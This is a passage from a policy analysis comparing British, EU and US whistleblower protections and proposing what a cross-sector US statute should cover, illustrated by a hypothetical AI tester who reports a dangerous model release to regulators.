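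The UK government has accepted part of the criticism. In *Disclosure of Information*, a written answer to Parliament, the junior minister Dearden (2025) said the framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended". The whistleblowing charity Protect published an open letter titled *UK whistleblowing law is stuck in 1998*. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a parliamentary group has proposed an independent Office for the Whistleblower and a ban on non-disclosure agreements in whistleblowing cases. Such an office could address what happens to the warning, which a tribunal cannot do.

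### The European Union's directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 required member states to write its minimum standards into national law by December 17, 2021. It covers breaches of EU law in many areas, including financial services, product and transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security. Member states can extend it to breaches of purely national law.

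The directive covers more people than any of the American laws. Besides employees, it protects contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and colleagues who help a whistleblower. It could protect an unpaid adviser to an AI developer, whom Grassley's bill would leave out.

Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They have to acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the whistleblower what they have done about it within three months. Authorities must also set up reporting channels, and a whistleblower can use these without telling the employer first. New York's law, by contrast, usually requires employees to try to notify their employer first.

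The directive protects people who go public if they have already reported to an authority, with or without telling the employer, and nobody took appropriate action in time. It also protects them if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that going to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little.

It also reverses the burden of proof. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". California's presumption is similar but applies only for 90 days.

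Unlike the British Act, the directive does not protect reports of danger unless they also report a breach. But a breach includes conduct that complies with the wording of EU rules while defeating their purpose. The EU's AI Act has also narrowed the gap for AI. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its Article 87 applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act.

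That article has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office had opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Until the article applied, people who reported a breach of the AI Act had the directive's full protection against retaliation only if the same facts also breached a law already on the directive's list, such as a product safety or privacy rule.

If the tester worked in Paris, releasing a model that helped with mass-casualty attacks might well be illegal, because the developer had not done enough to reduce the risk. The tester could report the release directly to the AI Office, and if the company dismissed the tester six weeks later, it would have to justify doing so. Google DeepMind's London staff cannot rely on the directive in the same way, because Britain has left the EU.

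There is little evidence on how well the directive works. Many countries were late to adopt it, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered five of them to pay penalties, including €34 million for Germany. The Commission found in 2024 that every member state had adopted the main provisions, but that some had done so badly, including on who qualifies for protection and how the law shields them from retaliation. There appears to be no EU-wide success rate to compare with the British 4 percent, because the directive calls for government figures on reports and investigations, not on the outcomes of retaliation claims. There is also not much experience yet of the AI provisions, which are four months old.

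### What could move into US law

| | Streamlining bill (2007) | FTC bill (2024 text) | Britain | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that breaks no law | Protected | Protected only if it could be unfair or deceptive | Protected | Usually not protected |
| Going to the press | Protected, with exceptions for secrecy | Not protected | Protected on conditions | Protected on conditions |
| Proof of retaliation | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence | The same | Disclosure must be the main reason for a dismissal | Presumed once the person shows a report and harm |
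| Contracts that forbid reports | Void | Unenforceable against reports to government | Void | Cannot waive the person's rights |

Congress could adopt some of these features without creating new institutions. It could copy the British wording on danger, or the sentence that voids gagging clauses, into any bill. It could also require internal reporting channels with deadlines, as California already does for large AI developers. The directive's system of minimum standards would suit a federal country too, because states could keep stronger laws, as they could have under the 2007 bill.

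A British-style law, with tiers of recipients for employees' reports, would be easy to write but would not work well for AI without a regulator in the middle tier. Neither Britain nor the US has such a regulator. Until Congress makes an agency responsible for AI risks, employees would be safer if the law's list of recipients included any federal agency and any member of Congress, rather than a set of approved regulators.

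Employment tribunals are harder to copy because the US has no general labor court. The nearest equivalents are the Labor Department's investigators and administrative law judges. But British experience suggests that the lack of tribunals matters less than it seems. Tribunals were supposed to be cheap and informal, yet whistleblowers describe them as slow, complex and expensive, and winners usually have to pay their own lawyers. American statutes generally make a losing employer pay the employee's legal costs, which gives lawyers a reason to take strong cases from people who could not otherwise afford a lawyer.

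The lack of general protection from unfair dismissal in the United States matters more. After a qualifying period, a British employer needs a fair reason to dismiss anyone and must follow a fair procedure. A British whistleblower who cannot prove that a report was the main reason for the dismissal may still win an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, while an American at-will employee who cannot prove the link usually gets nothing. An American statute therefore needs a more generous test than the British one, and the contributing-factor test is already more generous.

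At-will employment also complicates the EU's reversed burden of proof. European courts can ask whether a dismissal was "duly justified" because their employment laws say what justifies one. American law generally has no such standard, so a court would have to decide whether an honest but petty reason was enough. The WPA's test avoids this problem because a court can apply it without judging whether the employer's reason was good.

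Employers have a fair objection to adopting the European presumption without a time limit. An employee who made one report could challenge any later dismissal and force the company to justify it, a protection their colleagues would not have. This changes little for European employers, who already have to justify most dismissals. American employers would lose much of their freedom to dismiss workers at will, and some employees would have a reason to file a report just before a bad performance review. A limit like California's 90 days would reduce that incentive and still cover a dismissal like the tester's.

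## What the cases share and what a cross-sector statute would need to cover

The tester in the hypothetical case told a federal agency that a lawfully released model would help someone plan a mass-casualty attack. Whether the company could legally fire the tester for this depends on where the tester works, whether the company sells to the government and which official received the report. The table compares the main laws and bills on five questions that apply to any whistleblower law, and the last column gives the tester's chances of protection under each.

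| Law or bill | Who has protection | Reports it protects | Recipients | Link to be shown | Main remedy | The tester's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPA | Most federal civilian staff | Lawbreaking, waste, abuse, danger | Almost anyone, including the press | Contributing factor | Job and back pay | None (the evaluator has one) |
| Section 11(c) | Private employees generally | Workplace safety and health | Agencies, management | But for | Job and back pay, if the Labor Department sues | None |
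| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Staff of public companies and their contractors | Fraud, breaches of SEC rules | Supervisor, federal agency, Congress | Contributing factor | Job and back pay | None |
| Dodd-Frank | Employees generally | Securities violations | SEC | Report caused the retaliation | Job and double back pay | None |
| Federal contractor laws | Staff of contractors and grantees | Contract abuses, danger | Inspector general, Congress, contract officials and some others | Contributing factor | Job and back pay | Possible, if the company has a federal contract and the right official got the report |
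| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of law | Government, superiors | Contributing factor | Job and back pay | Only if the release seemed to break a rule, such as the company's safety framework |
| California, SB 53 | Safety staff at frontier developers | Catastrophic danger, breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authority, superiors | Contributing factor | Injunction; damages uncertain | Good, if the danger is large enough and of a listed kind |
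| New York, section 740 | Employees and individual contractors | Violations, danger | Supervisor, then public bodies | Report caused the retaliation | Job and back pay | Good, if the manager already knew and would not act |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations, danger | Supervisor, government agency | Report was one of the reasons | Job and back pay | Good |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) | Paid workers at almost any employer | Federal AI violations, weak security, mishandled danger | Supervisor, regulators, Congress | Contributing factor | Job and double back pay | Good, unless the company's response looked adequate |
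| Great American AI Act draft | Paid workers at almost any employer | Federal AI violations, the WPA's list | Supervisor, regulators, Congress | Contributing factor | Job and double back pay | Good, if courts accept the reference to the WPA |
| FTC bill (2024 text) | Workers at companies under the FTC | Violations of laws the FTC enforces | Government | Contributing factor | Triple back pay | Weak, unless the company's advertising was false |
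| Streamlining bill (2007) | Employees in almost any business | Violations in nine fields, any hazard | Almost anyone, including the press | Contributing factor | Job back during the case | Good |

### The gaps that recur

The most common gap is that a law protects only reports of legal violations. Of the laws in the table that are in force, only the contractor laws, SB 53 and the New York and Illinois statutes protect a private employee who reports a danger to the public that breaks no law.

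Coverage also tends to depend on facts about the employer that an employee can't control and may not know, such as whether it has listed its shares or still has its Pentagon contract. Employees can just as easily report to someone who isn't on a law's list of recipients. And none of these laws requires an agency to investigate a danger like the one the tester reported.

Other gaps matter more at AI companies than elsewhere. Outside organizations test models under unpaid partnerships. Researchers may have most of their savings in shares they can't yet sell, and some are in the country on visas their employer sponsors. The evidence for a warning can be a trade secret, and can also be dangerous to publish. AI companies have few federal rules to break, and no federal regulator oversees the whole field.

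Private employees have some advantages over federal ones. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, they can take a stalled complaint to a jury. Dodd-Frank doubles their back pay and offers monetary awards, and California and New York fully protect reports that are part of someone's job. Federal employees depend on officials the President can dismiss, and concern about the inspectors general is growing. POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* describes allegations that the Justice Department's inspector general's office refused to investigate a senior official. Congress should therefore copy the WPA's list of what people may report, but not its procedure.

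### Who could report, and what

A cross-sector statute could start with New York's definition of "employee", which includes former employees and individual contractors. Evaluators at outside testing firms are harder to cover. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone an employer has given access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or to safety information about it. They would also forbid retaliation by any entity that can influence the person's work through a written contract, so a developer could not have the evaluator taken off the project. For a general law, Congress would only need to replace "AI system" with something like "product, system or site", which would also cover a visiting safety inspector at a chemical plant.

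The cases also suggest protecting a "person" instead of an "individual", as the False Claims Act does, so that the testing organization itself could bring a claim. A developer that dislikes a finding can stop working with the whole organization. But lawmakers would have to decide how far to limit a developer's freedom to choose its testers, since it has to be able to drop a firm that does poor work. The remedy would probably have to be damages, because a court can hardly order two organizations to resume a voluntary partnership.

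The WPA's "substantial and specific danger" is the obvious model for what people may report, without the words "failure to appropriately respond" that S. 1792 adds. Congress would have to choose between requiring a reasonable belief and accepting a good-faith belief, as Illinois does. A reasonable belief seems the better choice for a law covering every industry, because it already allows for honest mistakes.

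*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025) proposes also protecting reports that a company has broken its public commitments. This would help in states where no law makes companies keep their safety promises, though, like SB 53, it could lead companies to promise less.

Congress could copy California's wording, which protects a report whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job. An employer could still criticize a tester for careless methods, but could not punish the tester for reporting what a sound test found.

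The statute should also protect colleagues who help with a report and people who refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Gitau and colleagues would protect a refusal only if the person reasonably believes that following the order would break the law. New York also protects people who refuse to take part in activity that is dangerous but legal. This broader protection is riskier for employers because one engineer could hold up a release, but the company can usually give the task to someone else.

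### Whom they could tell

The Institute for Law & AI recommends a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a government office that can handle secret information. The railroad and trucking whistleblower laws are precedents because they direct an agency to set up a process for reporting security problems. The Institute also suggests that, if companies worry about leaks, Congress could protect only reports to that office.

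Protecting only reports made to a single office would reassure companies, but if that office were slow or hostile, it could delay or suppress every warning. It would be safer to protect reports to any federal agency, any member of Congress and state attorneys general, and to create an office that employees know to contact first. That office would need staff who can interpret test results and secure systems to store them. It would also need a duty to respond, which Congress could model on the Special Counsel's 45-day review of federal employees' disclosures.

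It isn't obvious where to put this office. The FTC has the widest reach over business, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators in April 2026 that it must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). The Institute proposed putting the office in whichever agency collects reports from frontier developers, which was then the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also in Commerce, already tests models. The office could pass reports about other industries to their existing regulators.

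The office must also be able to confirm that it received a report. GAO found that a confidentiality law prevents the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from telling the Labor Department whether a person gave it information, even when that person has complained of retaliation for doing so. The IRS has asked Congress every year since fiscal 2021 to change the rules on sharing information. A new statute could let the office confirm a report whenever the whistleblower consents.

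Going public is the most disputed question. Gitau and colleagues would protect a public disclosure in any of three situations:

- the person has already reported internally or to an outside authority, and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time
- the person reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health
- the person reasonably believes that the usual channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence

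The proposal describes direct disclosure to the public as unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees can already go to the press under the WPA. It is close to the European directive and would be a sensible compromise. Its main weakness is that it excludes only classified information from protection. A company's data on how its model helps someone make a pathogen may not be classified, so the statute should protect a public warning but not the publication of details that would help someone cause the harm.

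### Proof, and help before a verdict

Most of the laws in the table already use the contributing-factor test and then require the employer to prove its defense by clear and convincing evidence, so this is the natural choice for a cross-sector statute. Congress should also define a contributing factor as one that affects the decision "in any way", since appeals courts disagree about whether that definition applies outside the WPA. Gitau and colleagues would add California's 90-day presumption of retaliation.

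A good legal test does little for employees who wait years for a hearing. Wilson and colleagues recount the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing. OSHA took nearly four years to investigate his retaliation complaint. Three years after that, he died by suicide while his deposition was under way. The aviation law he relied on has no kick-out provision, so employees can't take their case to court when the agency is slow to decide. A new statute should let them do so after 180 days, as Sarbanes-Oxley does.

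Even 180 days is a long time without a salary. Gitau and colleagues want courts to be able to order temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated. They would copy a California provision that lets the state's Labor Commissioner request such an order, and they note that federal mine safety law has a similar rule. SB 53 lets employees ask the court themselves, which would be better because an agency with a heavy caseload might never make the request.

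The 2007 bill would have required temporary reinstatement, which goes too far when a company has real reasons to distrust the employee with its secrets. A judge could instead order the company to keep paying the employee and let their equity vest, without restoring their access to unreleased models.

### Equity and visas

Back pay usually covers wages, which can be half or less of an AI researcher's total pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing median total pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Courts have sometimes allowed damages for lost stock, but they treat these losses as speculative, and one court recently held that stock options are not wages.

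Gitau and colleagues would add "equity or equity-like compensation" to the definition of back pay. Suppose a tester who earned a $300,000 salary and another $300,000 a year in shares is out of work for two years. Counting the shares would raise double back pay from $1.2 million to $2.4 million.

A private company's shares are hard to value because they have no daily market price and their value can rise or fall sharply during a lawsuit. A court could avoid part of the problem by ordering the company to hand over the shares that would have vested. It would still need a price for the doubled portion of the award, so the statute should specify the valuation date.

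Many employees of frontier companies hold H-1B or similar visas, which depend on the employer's sponsorship. If they lose their jobs, they may also have to leave the country and give up years of progress toward permanent residence. Gitau and colleagues propose treating it as retaliation when an employer withdraws or fails to renew a visa petition because the worker made a report. A worker who made a credible showing of this would get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. They take the idea from the POWER Act, a proposed immigration law.

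Workers would get the permits before winning their cases, because a victory is worth much less to someone who has already had to leave the country. But the permits could attract people who mainly want more time in the country, and Congress rarely agrees on immigration. If it can't agree on the permits, it could still add threats to a person's immigration status to the list of forbidden retaliation.

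### Contracts, penalties, awards and notice

Under most of the newer laws, a contract cannot waive an employee's rights. This helps an employee who knows the law and is ready to rely on it. One AI employee in a survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues believed that going to the government would have breached confidentiality agreements the employee had signed. A ban on silencing contracts, modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, would let an agency act against such an agreement before anyone tries to report.

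GAO describes a damaging kind of clause that requires people to tell the company whenever law enforcement contacts them. FTC officials told GAO that companies under investigation use the warning to prepare their answers. Some potential sources refuse to cooperate because of such agreements. By November 2024, the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reports, with penalties of up to $18 million, but only five over retaliation. A similar rule against impeding reports in every industry would need an agency willing to enforce it.

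Companies can also sue whistleblowers. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds warns that legal protections usually cover only employment retaliation, which leaves private-sector whistleblowers open to defamation suits and to false accusations that prompt a criminal investigation. Congress could model a broader protection on the immunity in the 2024 FTC bill, and it would also need to extend trade secret immunity to confidential reports of dangers that break no law.

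None of the federal AI bills would fine a company for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose a civil penalty of up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue per violation, and up to $10,000 for an individual. A company with $30 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million for firing one person. That is a very large sum, but it is the maximum, and the limit scales with the company's revenue. The criminal penalties they propose are harder to justify. An executive who deliberately retaliated against someone for reporting a public danger could face five years in prison. They expect few prosecutions and hope the threat will deter retaliation, but it could also make executives less willing to admit a mistake and settle.

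Awards are poorly suited to reports of danger, because when a danger breaks no law, there is no fine to share with the whistleblower. Congress could pay such awards from public funds, but someone would then have to decide what each warning was worth. Limiting awards to violations that lead to penalties would be simpler.

Requiring employers to notify employees of their rights would be a comparatively small burden. SB 53 already requires developers to do this for covered employees, and U.S. Congress' *CFTC Whistleblower Protection and Program Improvement Act of 2026* (2026) aims to do the same for people who report wrongdoing in commodities and derivatives markets. The notice should list the permitted recipients and the deadline, because people most often lose claims over these details. An employer that gave no notice could lose the right to object that a complaint was late.

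### Whether protection and awards bring in useful reports

All of this assumes that better protection leads to more useful reports, but the evidence for that is weaker than advocates tend to suggest. GAO interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organizations that work on disclosures. Most of the specialists said that fear of retaliation and unclear or overly strict confidentiality agreements keep people from reporting, and some mentioned the cost of a lawyer. GAO chose these organizations for their experience, so they can describe the obstacles well, but the interviews can't show how many more people would report under a better law.

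There is more data on awards:

| Program | Paid to whistleblowers | Money linked to their reports | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | Over $1.4 billion | About $7.9 billion collected | Since 2007 |
| SEC | Over $2.2 billion | $7.3 billion to $22 billion collected | To the end of fiscal 2024 |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Nearly $430 million | Over $3.7 billion in sanctions ordered | Since 2014 |

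The figures for the first two programs come from GAO, which calculated the SEC range from the legal limits on award size. The figures for the third come from The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Bipartisan CFTC Whistleblower Protection Act Introduced* (2026).

These sums show that insiders' reports can lead to very large cases. They don't show that the awards caused the reports, because some people would have come forward anyway and the agencies might have found some of the fraud without them. Sums of money are also of little use for judging warnings of physical danger. IRS and SEC officials told GAO they believe the programs make companies more careful, which is plausible, but they were judging their own programs.

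Wilson and colleagues cite research in which whistleblowing sped up the detection and correction of problems more than outside monitoring did. This research supports the value of whistleblowers but doesn't show how many more people would come forward under a new statute. They also report that after another Boeing whistleblower, Joshua Dean, died, ten more Boeing employees made their concerns public. The law had not changed, so people evidently speak up for reasons besides legal protection.

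A better test would compare New York and Illinois, which began to protect reports of danger, with the many states that had no such protection at the time. A researcher could count the safety reports that agencies received in both groups before and after the change, and check what share the agencies confirmed. The share matters because a law that doubled the number of reports would still fail if all the additional ones were unfounded.

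### The objections

Companies most often object that whistleblowers will leak trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that an employee can often report that a model is dangerous without revealing how the company built it, and can give any secret evidence only to the authorities. They add that few whistleblowers are known to have revealed trade secrets, but this is weak evidence, since people may have held back because disclosure is illegal. Their other arguments hold up well for confidential reports to the government, provided the agency can keep its own systems secure. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* likewise finds that S. 1792 protects more people than SB 53 while still safeguarding employers' legitimate interests.

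Better evidence supports the fear of unfounded reports and overloaded agencies. According to GAO, the IRS received hundreds of purely speculative claims in one year, and the SEC received more than 14,000 tips from two people in fiscal 2024. The SEC can now bar anyone who files three award claims unconnected to the case in question, but it has barred only a few people.

However, these are award programs, which anyone hoping for money can easily enter. Only someone whose job has been harmed can claim retaliation, so nobody could file thousands of claims. The reporting office would be more exposed to mass filings because anyone could send it a warning, and it would need a quick way to set aside reports with no evidence. The kick-out provision would reduce the Labor Department's load of retaliation complaints, but only by sending more cases to the courts. Congress would have to fund investigators,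 or workers would face the same delays as in Barnett's case.

Small firms can fairly object to the cost of a ban on retaliation. It costs an honest employer little until someone sues without good grounds, but then even a successful defense is expensive. Small firms already face some of this risk under state laws, which contain more than 1,400 anti-retaliation provisions, according to a Congressional Research Service memo described by GAO. Congress could exempt firms with fewer than 50 workers from running a formal reporting channel, as the European directive generally does, and let courts award legal fees to employers sued without basis, as New York does. It should not exempt small firms from the ban, because a ten-person company can also release something dangerous.

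Another objection is that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague for employers to follow. Sayidali and colleagues answer that federal law has used the phrase for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. This shows that judges can apply the phrase, but the tester would still struggle to show that the danger is specific. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence stating that a danger can be specific if the employee can identify its source and how it would cause harm. That would also help employers, since a general dislike of AI would clearly not qualify.

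The last objection is that a federal law could displace stronger state laws. In their December 2025 letter to Congress, published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups rejected any deal to pass S. 1792 in exchange for preempting state AI laws. They argued that preemption would leave employees with fewer violations to report and less reason to expect enforcement. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thinks that the bill as written would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

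They are right about preemption, but a whistleblower statute doesn't need to preempt state law, and Congress could copy the 2007 bill's clause preserving stronger state laws. Even the FRONTIER Act may come to preserve stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Lori Trahan is reworking the bill to preempt only state AI laws that are less strict, though her Republican coauthor has not yet agreed.

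### One general law or one for AI

A general statute would have better coverage than one limited to AI. Nobody would have to decide whether a product counts as AI, and employees would not lose protection because the danger they reported was of a kind the statute left out. In a 2026 letter to Meta, Senator Grassley raised an allegation that the company had fired two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with his office and the Senate Judiciary Committee. S. 1792 might give them a claim only if the inquiry related to AI. A general statute could protect anyone who helps a congressional investigation.

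One argument for a separate AI law, made by Sayidali and colleagues, is that a good whistleblower law targets the particular ways an industry silences its insiders, as finance laws came to do. But most of what they want for AI would be just as useful in other industries. Biotech startups also pay in shares, hospitals also employ people on visas, and companies of every kind use contracts to silence workers. The main thing AI needs of its own is an office that can understand and protect technical reports, and Congress could attach that office to a general law.

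The better argument for an AI law is that it could pass sooner. The 2007 bill never got a vote, while S. 1792 has sponsors from both parties and benefits from public concern about AI. But S. 1792 has been pending for more than 18 months, and Saxena found in September that none of the 11 bills containing most of the Great American AI Act draft had reached the House floor.

A Utah example suggests that whistleblower protection advances faster in a bill of its own. HB 286 would have given whistleblowers a right to sue and imposed new safety duties on AI developers. A state House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then declared in a letter that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter rejected the bill as a whole, so it isn't evidence that the White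 House objected to the whistleblower section, but that section failed along with the rest of the bill.

The new Congress could change the odds for either kind of law. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. A general labor law would therefore need Republican support, and any bill would need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Committee rivalries will also continue. Some incoming chairs are reportedly already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their committees.

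Congress would probably do best to pass a corrected S. 1792 first, on its own and without preemption, and to write its rules on proof, contracts and remedies so that a later law could extend them to everyone. The risk is that Congress never passes the later law, just as it never passed the 2007 bill.
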